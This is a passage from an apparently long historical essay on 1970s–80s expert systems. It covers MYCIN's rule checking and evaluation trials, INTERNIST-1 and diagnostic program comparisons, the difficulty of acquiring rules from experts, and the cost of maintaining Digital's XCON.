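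Some of the missing rules that a checker reports are not needed. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's chapter in the MYCIN team's book, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, gives pregnant men and alcoholic infants as examples of combinations that need no rule. A program that checks only the form of the rules cannot tell such combinations from real omissions, so a person has to review the list. The review can be useful too. When the checker once proposed a rule for an impossible combination, the discussion showed that several yes/no items were really alternative values of a single item. Replacing three yes/no items with one three-valued item reduces the number of combinations from eight to three.

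The opposite problem, a table that has no anomalies but is still wrong, is more dangerous. Suwa and colleagues print a second table, for the drug DTIC, in which the percentage of the dose depends on the white blood cell count. One rule gives 25% for counts from 1,500 up to 2,000, and another gives 50% for somewhat higher counts. The default is 100%, so the table on its own gives a full dose to patients with counts below 1,500 but a reduced dose to patients with better counts. The checker found no problems. Presumably other ONCOCIN rules postponed treatment at such low counts, but the checker examines each table separately and could not have confirmed that.

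A table also cannot reveal a condition that every rule leaves out. If no Cytoxan rule mentions kidney function, the table has no column for it and the checker reports no gap. O'Keefe and O'Leary note more generally that completeness checks can find signs of missing knowledge but cannot establish that the knowledge is complete.

### Testing MYCIN against specialists

Patient outcomes and laboratory results are poor standards for judging advice about antibiotics. A patient may die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong one, and the laboratory may eventually grow a rare bacterium that no competent physician would have expected. MYCIN's team therefore counted the system's advice as correct if specialists with the same information agreed with it, even if the specialists later turned out to be wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the team's book, gives this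 reasoning and describes three studies.

Shortliffe ran the earliest evaluation of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford assessed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections, mostly by reading printouts of the consultations. Their approval rate was just under 75%. They complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a printout, and critics pointed out that the specialists worked at the university where MYCIN was built.

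The team repeated the study in the mid-1970s with ten specialists, five of them from outside Stanford, and gave them copies of the patients' charts. The specialists received a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. Approval was again about 75%, although the team had considerably improved the rules since the first study.

The results were discouraging because the team had wanted approval in at least 90% of cases before physicians used the program on patients. But neither study measured how a human specialist would score on the same test. The specialists also knew they were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked an "adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

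The meningitis trial that Yu, Fagan and colleagues published in 1979 (*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*) corrected both faults. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient received, and those of five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the prescriptions. The team put the prescriptions in random order and in one format, and did not tell the evaluators that a program had written some of them.

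Eight evaluators each rated all 100 prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable, giving 800 judgements. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Cases (of 10) that most evaluators approved | Treatable infections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
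| Faculty member 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the student failed three times. Five of the seven failures in the last column came from one case of tuberculous meningitis, in which prescribers chose ordinary antibiotics or none.

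MYCIN prescribed penicillin in the three cases where it failed to get approval from most evaluators. For one of these patients, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted a second drug with it and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. In the other two cases, most evaluators preferred a pair of drugs. So the evaluators marked MYCIN down for treating too narrowly, although its drugs would have worked in all ten patients. The hospital's physicians also covered every organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

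### What ten cases can support

MYCIN outscored the student by a large margin, 28 ratings out of 80, but it outscored the best faculty member by only two, which a single evaluator could have reversed. The trial is good evidence that MYCIN's prescriptions for difficult meningitis cases were about as acceptable as those of Stanford's specialists, but poor evidence that they were better.

Yu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten prescribers equally and rejected it (p < 0.01). The test appears to have used 80 scores, one from each evaluator for each prescriber. It therefore accounted for variation between evaluators but not between patients, and another ten patients could have produced a different ranking. The small number of patients also makes the zero in the last column weaker evidence than it looks. A program that missed a treatable infection in one case out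 of five would still miss none in ten cases about 11% of the time.

Yu and colleagues deliberately chose varied and difficult cases, because ten consecutive patients might have been too similar to test anybody. The 65% figure therefore does not estimate how often specialists would accept MYCIN's advice on an ordinary ward. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases, probably for every prescriber.

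Choosing test cases in proportion to how often they occur can also mislead. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a system that predicts bankruptcy. Only about 2% to 5% of American firms go bankrupt in a year, so a program that always predicted survival would be right at least 95% of the time and would never find a failing firm. The test needs many more bankrupt firms than a random sample would contain, and the evaluators should then report missed bankruptcies and false alarms separately.

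The trial also left out most of what happens in a clinic. The program received a careful written summary of each case, and nobody measured whether busy physicians would enter the same facts or whether using the program helped patients. Yu and colleagues left these questions for later studies.

### When the experts disagree

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the Stanford group, went back to the 800 judgements to see how far the evaluators agreed with each other. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time on average. That is little better than chance. The evaluators accepted 428 of the 800, or 53.5%, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time:

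0.535² + 0.465² = 0.50.

For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable" had the support of six of the eight evaluators.

This much disagreement makes it hard to tell good prescribers from bad ones. If the evaluators had tossed coins, every prescriber would have scored about 40 out of 80. The actual ratings were less random than that, since the student clearly came last. But random variation still pulls scores towards the middle, so the evaluators' inconsistency may explain some of the similarity between MYCIN and the faculty.

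Letsinger looked for a correctable cause of the disagreement. No small group of awkward cases or prescribers accounted for it, and distinguishing strict evaluators from lenient ones did not help. There were slight signs of two schools of thought, but one evaluator agreed with both. Some ratings, 4.6% of the judgements, were inconsistent. In 15 cases an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in 22 cases an evaluator gave different ratings to identical prescriptions for the same patient. These inconsistencies may have arisen because the forms showed doses as well as drugs, and some evaluators considered the dose despite being told to ignore it.

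Letsinger also treated the evaluators as prescribers and scored each one's treatments by the ratings of the others. Their average was 69.9%. A program that imitated a leading specialist perfectly would therefore probably score about 70% on this test, which makes the original target of 90% seem unrealistic and MYCIN's 65% seem respectable. But the evaluators had a small advantage, because they could see the ten prescriptions before writing their own, and the list may have reminded them of options.

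Studies of language models still use this kind of design. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) compares AMIE, a medical language model from Google, with primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. Three specialists judged whether each list of possible diagnoses contained the right one, and the majority view was used. AMIE's lists contained the right diagnosis significantly more often than the physicians' lists. A majority vote counts a two-to-one decision the same as a unanimous one, so readers also need to know how often the specialists agreed.

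### Published hard cases

When pathologists can settle the diagnosis, a program can be tested without relying on experts' approval. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports such a test. The program uses profiles of over 500 diseases, which took 15 person-years to compile, rather than if-then rules. Each profile lists findings with two scores assigned by judgment, one for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and one for how often the disease produces it. The program adds points to a disease's score for findings the disease explains, and subtracts points for findings it does not explain and for expected findings that are absent. It accepts a diagnosis once that diagnosis's score is 90 points ahead of its competitors.

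The test cases came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert, the discussant, reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital before the pathologist gives the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 cases from 1969 and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in INTERNIST-1's knowledge base. Of the 43 major diagnoses in those cases, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's physicians 28, and the discussants 35. These counts include tentative answers, where the correct disease was at the top of an unresolved list. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while the physicians and the discussants each named 13.

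On this evidence, the program came close to the hospital's physicians but was clearly behind the discussants. However, the exclusion of 23 cases makes its results look better. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program found 58% of the diagnoses it knew about (25 of 43) and none of the others, it would find about 41% to 44% of the diagnoses in an unfiltered set. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

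The program's most frequent fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profiles listed both causes and effects without distinguishing them. In another case it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis, because it could not tell which organ was pressing on the stomach. A check for conflicts and gaps would have found neither fault, because the profiles were consistent with each other.

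Commercial programs followed, including QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner et al., 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant. No program was best on every measure. Each program also suggested an average of about two diagnoses per case that the experts considered relevant but had not thought of themselves. The programs are therefore more useful for prompting a physician, who can discard the bad suggestions, than for replacing one.

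Later studies show how much such scores depend on the test. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled the studies of these programs and found average rates of 62% for Iliad, 64% for QMR, 68% for Dxplain and 81% for Meditel. The studies of Iliad differed so much that the 95% interval for its average ran from 38% to 86%.

Which program does better can depend on the test cases. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022) compares two newer programs, Memem7 and IsabelHealth. On 74 cases from Afghanistan, Memem7 found the experts' diagnosis 54% of the time and IsabelHealth 30%. On 46 cases from Coliquio, an online network for doctors, Memem7 found it 33% of the time and IsabelHealth 74%. A hospital choosing between the two would want them tested on patients like its own.

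### Rerunning old cases

Each of these tests describes a system at one moment, and its builders then go on changing it. A new rule that corrects one case can spoil another that used to work. Suppose that in an old case MYCIN gave bacteroides a certainty of 0.3. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so a rule that depends on bacteroides applies and puts metronidazole on the list of drugs. Someone then adds a weak rule to fix a different patient's diagnosis, and it happens to contribute −0.15 against bacteroides in the old case as well. The new certainty is

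(0.3 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 0.18.

The condition now fails, so metronidazole disappears from the list. The two rules do not contradict each other, and each may be sensible on its own.

*The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases on the computer and rerunning all of them after each change, which programmers call regression testing. EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without the medical rules, had a tool that compared the result of a consultation with the stored correct answer. The tool then explained why the system had reached any wrong conclusions or missed any right ones, so a builder could see which rule had caused the trouble.

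Storing experts' verdicts in a library makes good use of their time, because a computer can then compare new results with them as often as the builders like. In MYCIN's second study, some specialists took more than a year to return their forms.

A library of test cases cannot reveal damage to kinds of cases it does not contain, and a system that departs from a stored answer is not always wrong. When experts agree with each other only 59% of the time, another specialist would reject some of the stored answers. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a personnel selection system, which one of them helped develop, that disagreed with the recorded decision in several test cases. The system was right, because the expert had missed or misread something.

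A perfect score on the library is also weak evidence of how the system will perform on new patients, because the builders have adjusted the rules until those cases come out right. By 1973 the MYCIN team had run perhaps a hundred blood infection cases through the program and revised the rules whenever one went wrong. Miller and colleagues had done the same with hundreds of cases, many of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They chose their trial cases from the journal's 1969 issues because they had not yet used any from that year, and they left the knowledge base unchanged throughout the trial.

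## Why getting knowledge from experts into rules was slow

When MYCIN got a test case wrong, the team needed a specialist who knew what the program should have concluded and a knowledge engineer who could turn the correction into a rule. The Stanford group had met this problem before it began MYCIN. *Knowledge Engineering* credits the observation to *Rediscovering Some Problems of Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Organic Chemistry* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1970), a chapter about DENDRAL. Later writers more often cite *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), which called the acquisition of knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building practical systems. *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) described the bottleneck as "well-known".

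### Why knowledge was the limit

Feigenbaum thought that a cleverer program could not make up for a slow supply of knowledge. He believed a program's performance comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge it holds, and only secondarily from the power of its inference method, so programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". He and his DENDRAL colleagues had argued this from the example of human experts. A chess master is unlikely to also be an expert at algebra, which suggests that expertise is mostly knowledge of one subject.

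His evidence came from DENDRAL. For one nitrogen compound, the program's knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the team added a simple theory for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data, only the correct structure remained.

The claim is a little too strong even for DENDRAL, because one of the program's strengths came from its method. The part that listed possible structures used an algorithm mathematically proven to include each one exactly once, and Feigenbaum reported that no human could match it at that task. But DENDRAL rivalled expert chemists at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules whose specialists had supplied rules. If a program performs well only where it has rules, the speed of rule writing limits how fast the whole project can progress.

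### The six-step loop

Once the MYCIN team had settled on a way of describing infections, its engineers and specialists worked in a cycle, which *Knowledge Engineering* sets out in six steps:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the rule base.
3. The engineer reruns some old cases.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the engineer discusses it with the expert, and they return to step 1.
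5. The expert tries the program on new cases until one goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, unless a substantial number of new cases has gone through without trouble.

One correction could take several passes through this loop, and most passes needed both people. The team considered the loop one of the main problems in building an expert system.

However, much of the time went on other work, especially in the early years. Experts kept suggesting kinds of knowledge that the program could not yet use, so the engineers had to rewrite code before they could enter the corresponding rules. In February 1976, for example, Bruce Buchanan asked a colleague to restructure MYCIN's patient records so that rules could deal with the timing of events. The engineers also spent considerable time learning how the specialists thought about infection in general, and some time rethinking the program's whole approach.

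The rule counts fit this account. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and about 500 three years later, so it gained roughly two rules a week, far fewer than someone could have typed in that time.

### Knowledge that experts do not state

Feigenbaum wrote that much of an expert's knowledge is private, because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had called this tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example that people can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to explain how.

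Feigenbaum also believed that an engineer could bring such knowledge out by working through many specific problems with the expert. His example was PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests for the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. It ran on MYCIN's inference engine, but its 55 rules came from one lung specialist, and no medical textbook contained them. One rule supports emphysema at 0.9 if four findings are present together:

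- at least mild obstruction of the airways;
- at least mild trouble passing gas from the lungs to the blood;
- a total lung capacity of at least 110% of the predicted figure;
- a ratio of trapped air to lung capacity at least 10 points above the predicted figure.

The engineers extracted the rules using 100 cases they had chosen to cover the range of lung diseases. They wrote down what the specialist told them, ran more cases, and showed him the results. He was "sometimes surprised, sometimes frustrated" by gaps in his rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. The engineers then tested the finished program on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in about 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on whether a one-degree difference in severity counted as agreement.

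Work on PUFF suggests that experts can often state a rule when a case calls for it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. But PUFF is a favourable example, because the field was narrow and most of the evidence was already numerical. In the soybean experiment, however, the experts' written rules put the right disease first far less often than rules a program had derived from cases.

Experts leave some knowledge unstated because it is too obvious. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a sample had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted this. Any physician could have supplied the missing rule but would not have thought to state it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, lists the episode among the faults that users could provoke through malice or ignorance.

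### Settling the words and the concepts

A knowledge engineer, almost by definition, knows far less about the subject than the expert does. Experts therefore use the vocabulary they would use with a beginner, and *Knowledge Engineering* points out that this vocabulary is probably too limited for expert-level problem solving. The engineers have trouble with language too, and Bennett and Engelmore describe them struggling to find comparisons with earlier projects, such as "Well, in MYCIN we did this".

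Even ordinary words caused problems. One of MYCIN's questions was whether the patient had received an "adequate" dose of an earlier drug. Rules depended on the answer, so the advice was sound only if the physician using the program and the expert who wrote the rule meant the same thing by "adequate". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that rule writers could attach a clarification, which the program printed when a user typed a question mark. These clarifications reduced the ambiguity but could not remove it.

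Before anyone can write rules, the expert and the engineer also have to decide what the rules will be about. Bennett and Engelmore describe this step for SACON, a system that advised engineers on using MARC, a large program for simulating the strength of structures such as aircraft wings. Newcomers needed about a year to learn all of MARC's options, because they knew what they wanted to find out but not which settings to use.

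SACON reasoned in a fixed series of steps. An engineer described the parts of the structure and the forces on each part. The program estimated the stress from each force, combined the estimates, and used the totals to identify behaviours such as fatigue or cracking. It then chose among 36 kinds of analysis based on the worst behaviours. Under one rule, fatigue is a concern if the part is metal, the user can tolerate an error of 5% to 30%, the stress is above 0.9 on SACON's scale, and the load will recur between 1,000 and 10,000 times. The team could not have written that rule until it had chosen those quantities and decided to use fatigue as an intermediate conclusion.

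Bennett and Engelmore call such a plan an inference structure, and warn that without one the expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts". When a rule base is hard to build, they suspect that the plan is at fault as much as the rule format.

A bad plan is also hard to notice. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the Stanford team was always tempted to add more rules before reconsidering the whole framework. The team eventually gave up MYCIN's framework for some tasks, including choosing drugs in MYCIN itself and the cancer protocols in ONCOCIN.

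### Rules that depend on each other

The team had assumed that experts could write a new rule without looking at the others or considering how the inference engine would use it. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that both assumptions were wrong. Some experts worked better when they could see similar rules, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor without a comparison. They also sometimes needed to know how a rule would affect the rest of a consultation.

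MYCIN's treatment of the word "or" shows why. Suppose an expert believes that any of three signs suggests a disease at 0.5, and that a second or third sign adds nothing. MYCIN did not accept "or" as the main link between conditions, and the team encouraged rule writers to write a separate rule for each sign. If a patient has all three, the engine combines them to

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875,

although the expert meant 0.5. Carli Scott, a member of the team, found a way to pack the three signs into a single condition, which does give 0.5. An expert who knows nothing about the combining formula has no reason to prefer one version to the other, because in English they look the same. The team noticed the problem in the mid-1970s and could easily have changed the program, but never did, because no clear need arose.

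### The argument over Victor Yu's numbers

In early 1976 Victor Yu, the physician who later led the meningitis trial, was writing MYCIN's meningitis rules. He had many small pieces of clinical evidence to encode, and he gave some rules certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. These were below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so none of those rules could establish anything alone. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* prints the emails that followed, from 26 February to 3 March.

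The threshold made tiny differences important. Two rules of 0.1 that support the same organism combine to 0.19, and MYCIN ignores the organism. If the author raises one of them to 0.15, the pair gives

1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.235,

and MYCIN considers it.

Scott reported that Yu had adjusted his factors until they worked with the threshold and the combining formula, and had then kept the scale fixed. If the program later made a mistake, Yu looked for missing knowledge and left the numbers alone. Scott was satisfied with this, but Buchanan and William Clancey were not. Buchanan did not want Yu to come to depend on a formula that the team hoped to improve soon.

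Clancey had found that changing a certainty factor by as much as 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded, as long as the factor stayed above the threshold of 0.2. Below that threshold, small changes determined which rules succeeded. He did not believe that Yu or anyone else could weigh a fact without considering the rest of the case. He also suspected that several of Yu's small rules were fragments of one larger rule, which he wanted written out in full. Yu replied that he had separated the conditions because he believed they were independent, and because separate rules covered subtle clinical situations that he would otherwise have missed.

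Jan Aikins, another member of the group, asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. She thought medicine was too inexact to support ever finer steps, and expected specialists elsewhere to reject Stanford's numbers. She added that choosing factors took time away from adding medical knowledge.

Yu disagreed with Aikins on every point. He wrote that it was easy to add a rule to MYCIN but hard to justify it, or to repair the program when the new rule led to the wrong treatment. He argued that a doctor in Boston would find Yu's rules easier to extend than the older ones on blood infections, because Yu's came with a scale. He also thought the team needed to know if a specialist on the East Coast disagreed with a number and had data. He answered the complaint about wasted time by referring Aikins to Matthew 7:24–27, the parable of the man who built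 his house on rock.

Clancey then worked through his umbrella example and changed his mind about the source of the problem. He concluded that any rule could depend on another, whatever its certainty factor. He even thought that a rule with a very small factor might be more likely to be independent, because an author who knew how to combine it with something else would have written a stronger rule.

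The 1979 rounding experiment supports Clancey and Aikins on precision. Rounding the factors to multiples of 0.2, so that 0.05 became 0 and 0.15 became 0.2, left every meningitis patient's treatment unchanged. Yu still had a good point about the scale, which gave the next author something to follow, and Buchanan agreed with him that the factors needed firm reference points.

Experts also had to combine several judgments in each certainty factor. One MYCIN rule suggests *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns. Other bacteria can infect burns too, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule's factor reflects both the probability of *Pseudomonas* and the danger of missing it. A low factor could also mean that the author doubted the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that a factor is best understood as the importance of acting on a conclusion. The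 team had considered separating the probability of a conclusion from the harm of getting it wrong, but its specialists were unwilling or unable to supply so many numbers.

### What the tools achieved

The earliest remedy was an editor that restated a rule in English, as MYCIN did when it split the stain and the shape in RULE200. Later versions in EMYCIN corrected spelling, rejected impossible values, and warned the author if a new rule contradicted or subsumed an old one. Experts could also type rules in shorthand. These features removed clerical errors, and the team found that its attention moved from the mechanics of editing to the content of the rules. *Knowledge Engineering* concludes that separating the rules from the program had made knowledge acquisition simpler, though less than the team had hoped.

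TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis built for his 1976 doctoral thesis, went further by involving the expert when a case failed. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) shows a session in which MYCIN has attributed an infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error and starts with *Pseudomonas*.

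TEIRESIAS prints RULE184, which supports *Pseudomonas* with a certainty of 0.3 if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen and its category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but objects that the category should have been known, because the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then prints the two rules that might have concluded this and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert agrees that neither rule should have applied, so a rule is missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert to add one.

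The expert types a rule that if the patient has primary bacteremia (a blood infection with no known source elsewhere in the body) and the sample came from a sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misreads the two conditions as four, because it interprets the sentence word by word and "infection" matches two different conditions in its vocabulary. The expert corrects this with a few commands. Once the category is known, RULE184 no longer applies, which removes the wrong diagnosis.

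The expert in this session has to give one rule that reaches a given conclusion and would apply to this patient, rather than answer a broad question such as "What do you know about blood infections?" That makes it easier for experts to state a rule they may never have put into words.

The session was a demonstration rather than a trial, since Davis created the error himself by deleting an existing rule. He also assumed that the concepts and the inference method were already correct, so TEIRESIAS could not help with a bad inference structure. The infectious-disease specialists who worked with the team never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely, although much of it went into EMYCIN.

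ROGET, which James Bennett described in 1983, dealt with the stage that TEIRESIAS assumed was already complete. It asked the expert what a new system should decide, what evidence was available, and how the evidence led to the decisions. It contained no knowledge of the new subject, but it did contain knowledge of how earlier rule bases were organised. For example, it could suggest separating "hard" evidence from instruments and laboratories from "soft" evidence in people's reports. *Knowledge Engineering* calls it an important step and adds that much more remained to be done.

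Interviewing also improved without any software. The SACON team made its greatest progress when the engineer "played EMYCIN" by acting out backward chaining with the expert. The engineer began with SACON's goal and asked the expert for the rules needed at each step. This produced rules in an order that made sense and taught the expert how the program would use them.

*Major Lessons from This Work* calls the team's attempts to replace the knowledge engineer "largely unsuccessful". The team also had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts, and the best solution it found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rule base coherent.

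### How many rules a day

Three projects that used MYCIN's engine reported how long their rules took. CLOT, the third of them, diagnosed bleeding disorders.

| System | Rules | Reported effort | Hours per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | 55 | under 50 hours of the expert's time, not counting the engineers' | under 1 (expert only) |
| SACON | 170 | two person-months of the expert's time, and about as much again to enter and test the rules | about 4 |
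| CLOT | about 60 | 60 person-hours over three days | about 1 |

SACON's developers averaged two rules per person per eight-hour day, and CLOT's averaged eight. Bennett and Engelmore estimated that each further rule in SACON would take only about two hours, presumably because the developers had done much of the work of working out the concepts while writing the early rules.

CLOT's speed is less impressive than it looks because its "expert" was a third-year medical student and no specialist had refined the result. EMYCIN's editing tools had also improved since SACON. The three projects differed in subject, expert and tools, and no team tried two interviewing methods on the same expert, so we cannot tell from the figures how much time any one remedy saved.

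Entering rules was a small part of the total work. At SACON's four hours per rule, MYCIN's 500 rules would have taken 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year, but the project took much longer. Most of the effort went into deciding what the rules should be about and finding out where they failed.

### Was the expert the wrong source?

Some critics thought the whole enterprise wrongly assumed that experts have rules to extract. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that only beginners follow rules, while experts recognise situations that resemble ones they have met before. In their view, an expert who has to supply rules will fall back on the ones beginners learn. This fits with psychologists' evidence that experts tend to justify their decisions rather than report how they reached them.

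Researchers who favoured modelling replied that the method was at fault. The best-known modelling method was KADS, which European researchers developed in the 1980s, with the University of Amsterdam in a leading role. It treated knowledge acquisition as building a model of a task rather than extracting ready-made rules from an expert. Before choosing a rule format, the engineer described the facts of the subject, the kinds of inference, and the order of the work separately. For MYCIN, that would mean recording the fact that bacteroides is anaerobic separately from the order of a consultation, which goes from findings to organisms to drugs. KADS also offered ready-made models for common tasks such as diagnosis, so engineers did not have to start from scratch.

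MYCIN's history gives this reply some support. *Major Lessons from This Work* observes that the rules mixed definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), causes (streptomycin can cause deafness) and rough statistics without distinguishing them. The team's limited experience with later systems suggested that separating these kinds of knowledge made a rule base easier to build and maintain. SACON's inference structure served some of the same purposes as a KADS model, and Bennett and Engelmore thought it reduced the time and cost of development.

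The critics' argument is also weaker than it seems, because a rule base can reach good conclusions without copying the expert's thinking. PUFF agreed with the specialist nearly every time, and outside evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions about as highly as those of Stanford's faculty. Extracting knowledge from experts worked well in these narrow fields, so it was not hopeless in principle.

But the critics were right that experts do not simply read out stored rules. PUFF's specialist was surprised by the consequences of his own rules, and the expert in Davis's session produced a rule only in response to a particular failure. In both projects the expert was most useful as a judge of cases, and the rules were built around those judgements. Later methods relied on such judgements even more. With ripple-down rules, an expert only has to correct wrong conclusions, and programs that learn from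 examples need only the expert's diagnoses.

Modelling helps most with concepts, vocabulary and the interactions between rules. It helps much less in the last stage of a project, when the framework is fixed and the team adds single rules for obscure cases, because somebody still has to find each case and ask a specialist about it. The Stanford team found that specialists seemed to have less time as the subject became more complex.

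## Why large rule bases were hard to maintain

An expert system in daily use has to keep up with changes in its subject. A manufacturer's rule base, for example, goes out of date whenever the manufacturer starts selling a new part. Digital Equipment Corporation had this problem with R1, which the company called XCON and used to configure its minicomputers.

### XCON

Digital let customers choose components one by one, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Some orders lacked essential parts, and others included parts that would not work together. Staff checked the orders by hand, and Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to do this. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program for the job, as he recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981).

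XCON read an order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components went. It used forward chaining and took about 1,000 steps on a typical order, with an average of three possible moves at each step.

The first version of R1 took three person-months, had about 250 rules, and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, so handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on Digital's 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Only two of them were at the level of detail human configurers worked at. The team corrected the faults after each group of ten orders, so the program had improved by the time it configured the later ones.

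Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University page, reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy by 1986, and puts the estimated savings at $25 million a year. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have contained an error.

Keeping R1 running was harder than Digital expected. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Stephen Polit, who worked at Digital, recalls that nobody in the company's maintenance group knew the language R1's rules were written in. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for such work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

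Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. At a reunion of people from the expert-system business, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum said that Digital spent $2.7 million a year, in 1987 dollars, on maintaining XCON because the company's products kept changing. That is nearly $900 for each changed rule.

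If the savings estimate is right, maintaining XCON cost only about a ninth of what it saved, so the upkeep was well worth it. But few companies had a problem worth $25 million a year, and savings of $1 million would not have covered the cost of a team like Digital's.

### How a new rule changes the effect of old ones

The number of changes mattered more because the changes were not independent of one another. XCON's rules were written in OPS, a language whose inference engine compares every rule with the current state of the problem and then picks one to apply. If two rules fit and one uses all the facts that the other uses plus others, OPS picks the more specific rule.

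McDermott gives a rule that applies when XCON is placing modules in a cabinet, the current module is a multiplexer (a device that connects several terminals), and there are enough free slots. The rule makes the program check for space on a panel before it goes any further. Suppose the rule base already had a general rule, invented here, that puts any module into any slots that fit. Until someone adds the multiplexer rule, the general rule handles multiplexers too. Afterwards, the multiplexer rule always runs first when both apply, although nobody has edited the general rule.

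If the panel has no space, the multiplexer goes elsewhere and leaves its slots free for the next module, so the rules for that module apply to a different arrangement. An engineer who later changes the general rule to keep a spare slot in every cabinet may find that the change does not affect multiplexers, and will not understand why without knowing that the more specific rule exists.

MYCIN's rules interfered with each other through the arithmetic of certainty factors, and XCON's did so because one rule could change the situation before another ran. McDermott thought that adding knowledge to XCON was straightforward and mentioned the more specific rule only as an exception. But he was writing about a program with several hundred rules. With 750 rules, about 280,000 pairs might interact, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million might. XCON grouped its rules by subtask, which removed many of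 these pairs but not those within a group.

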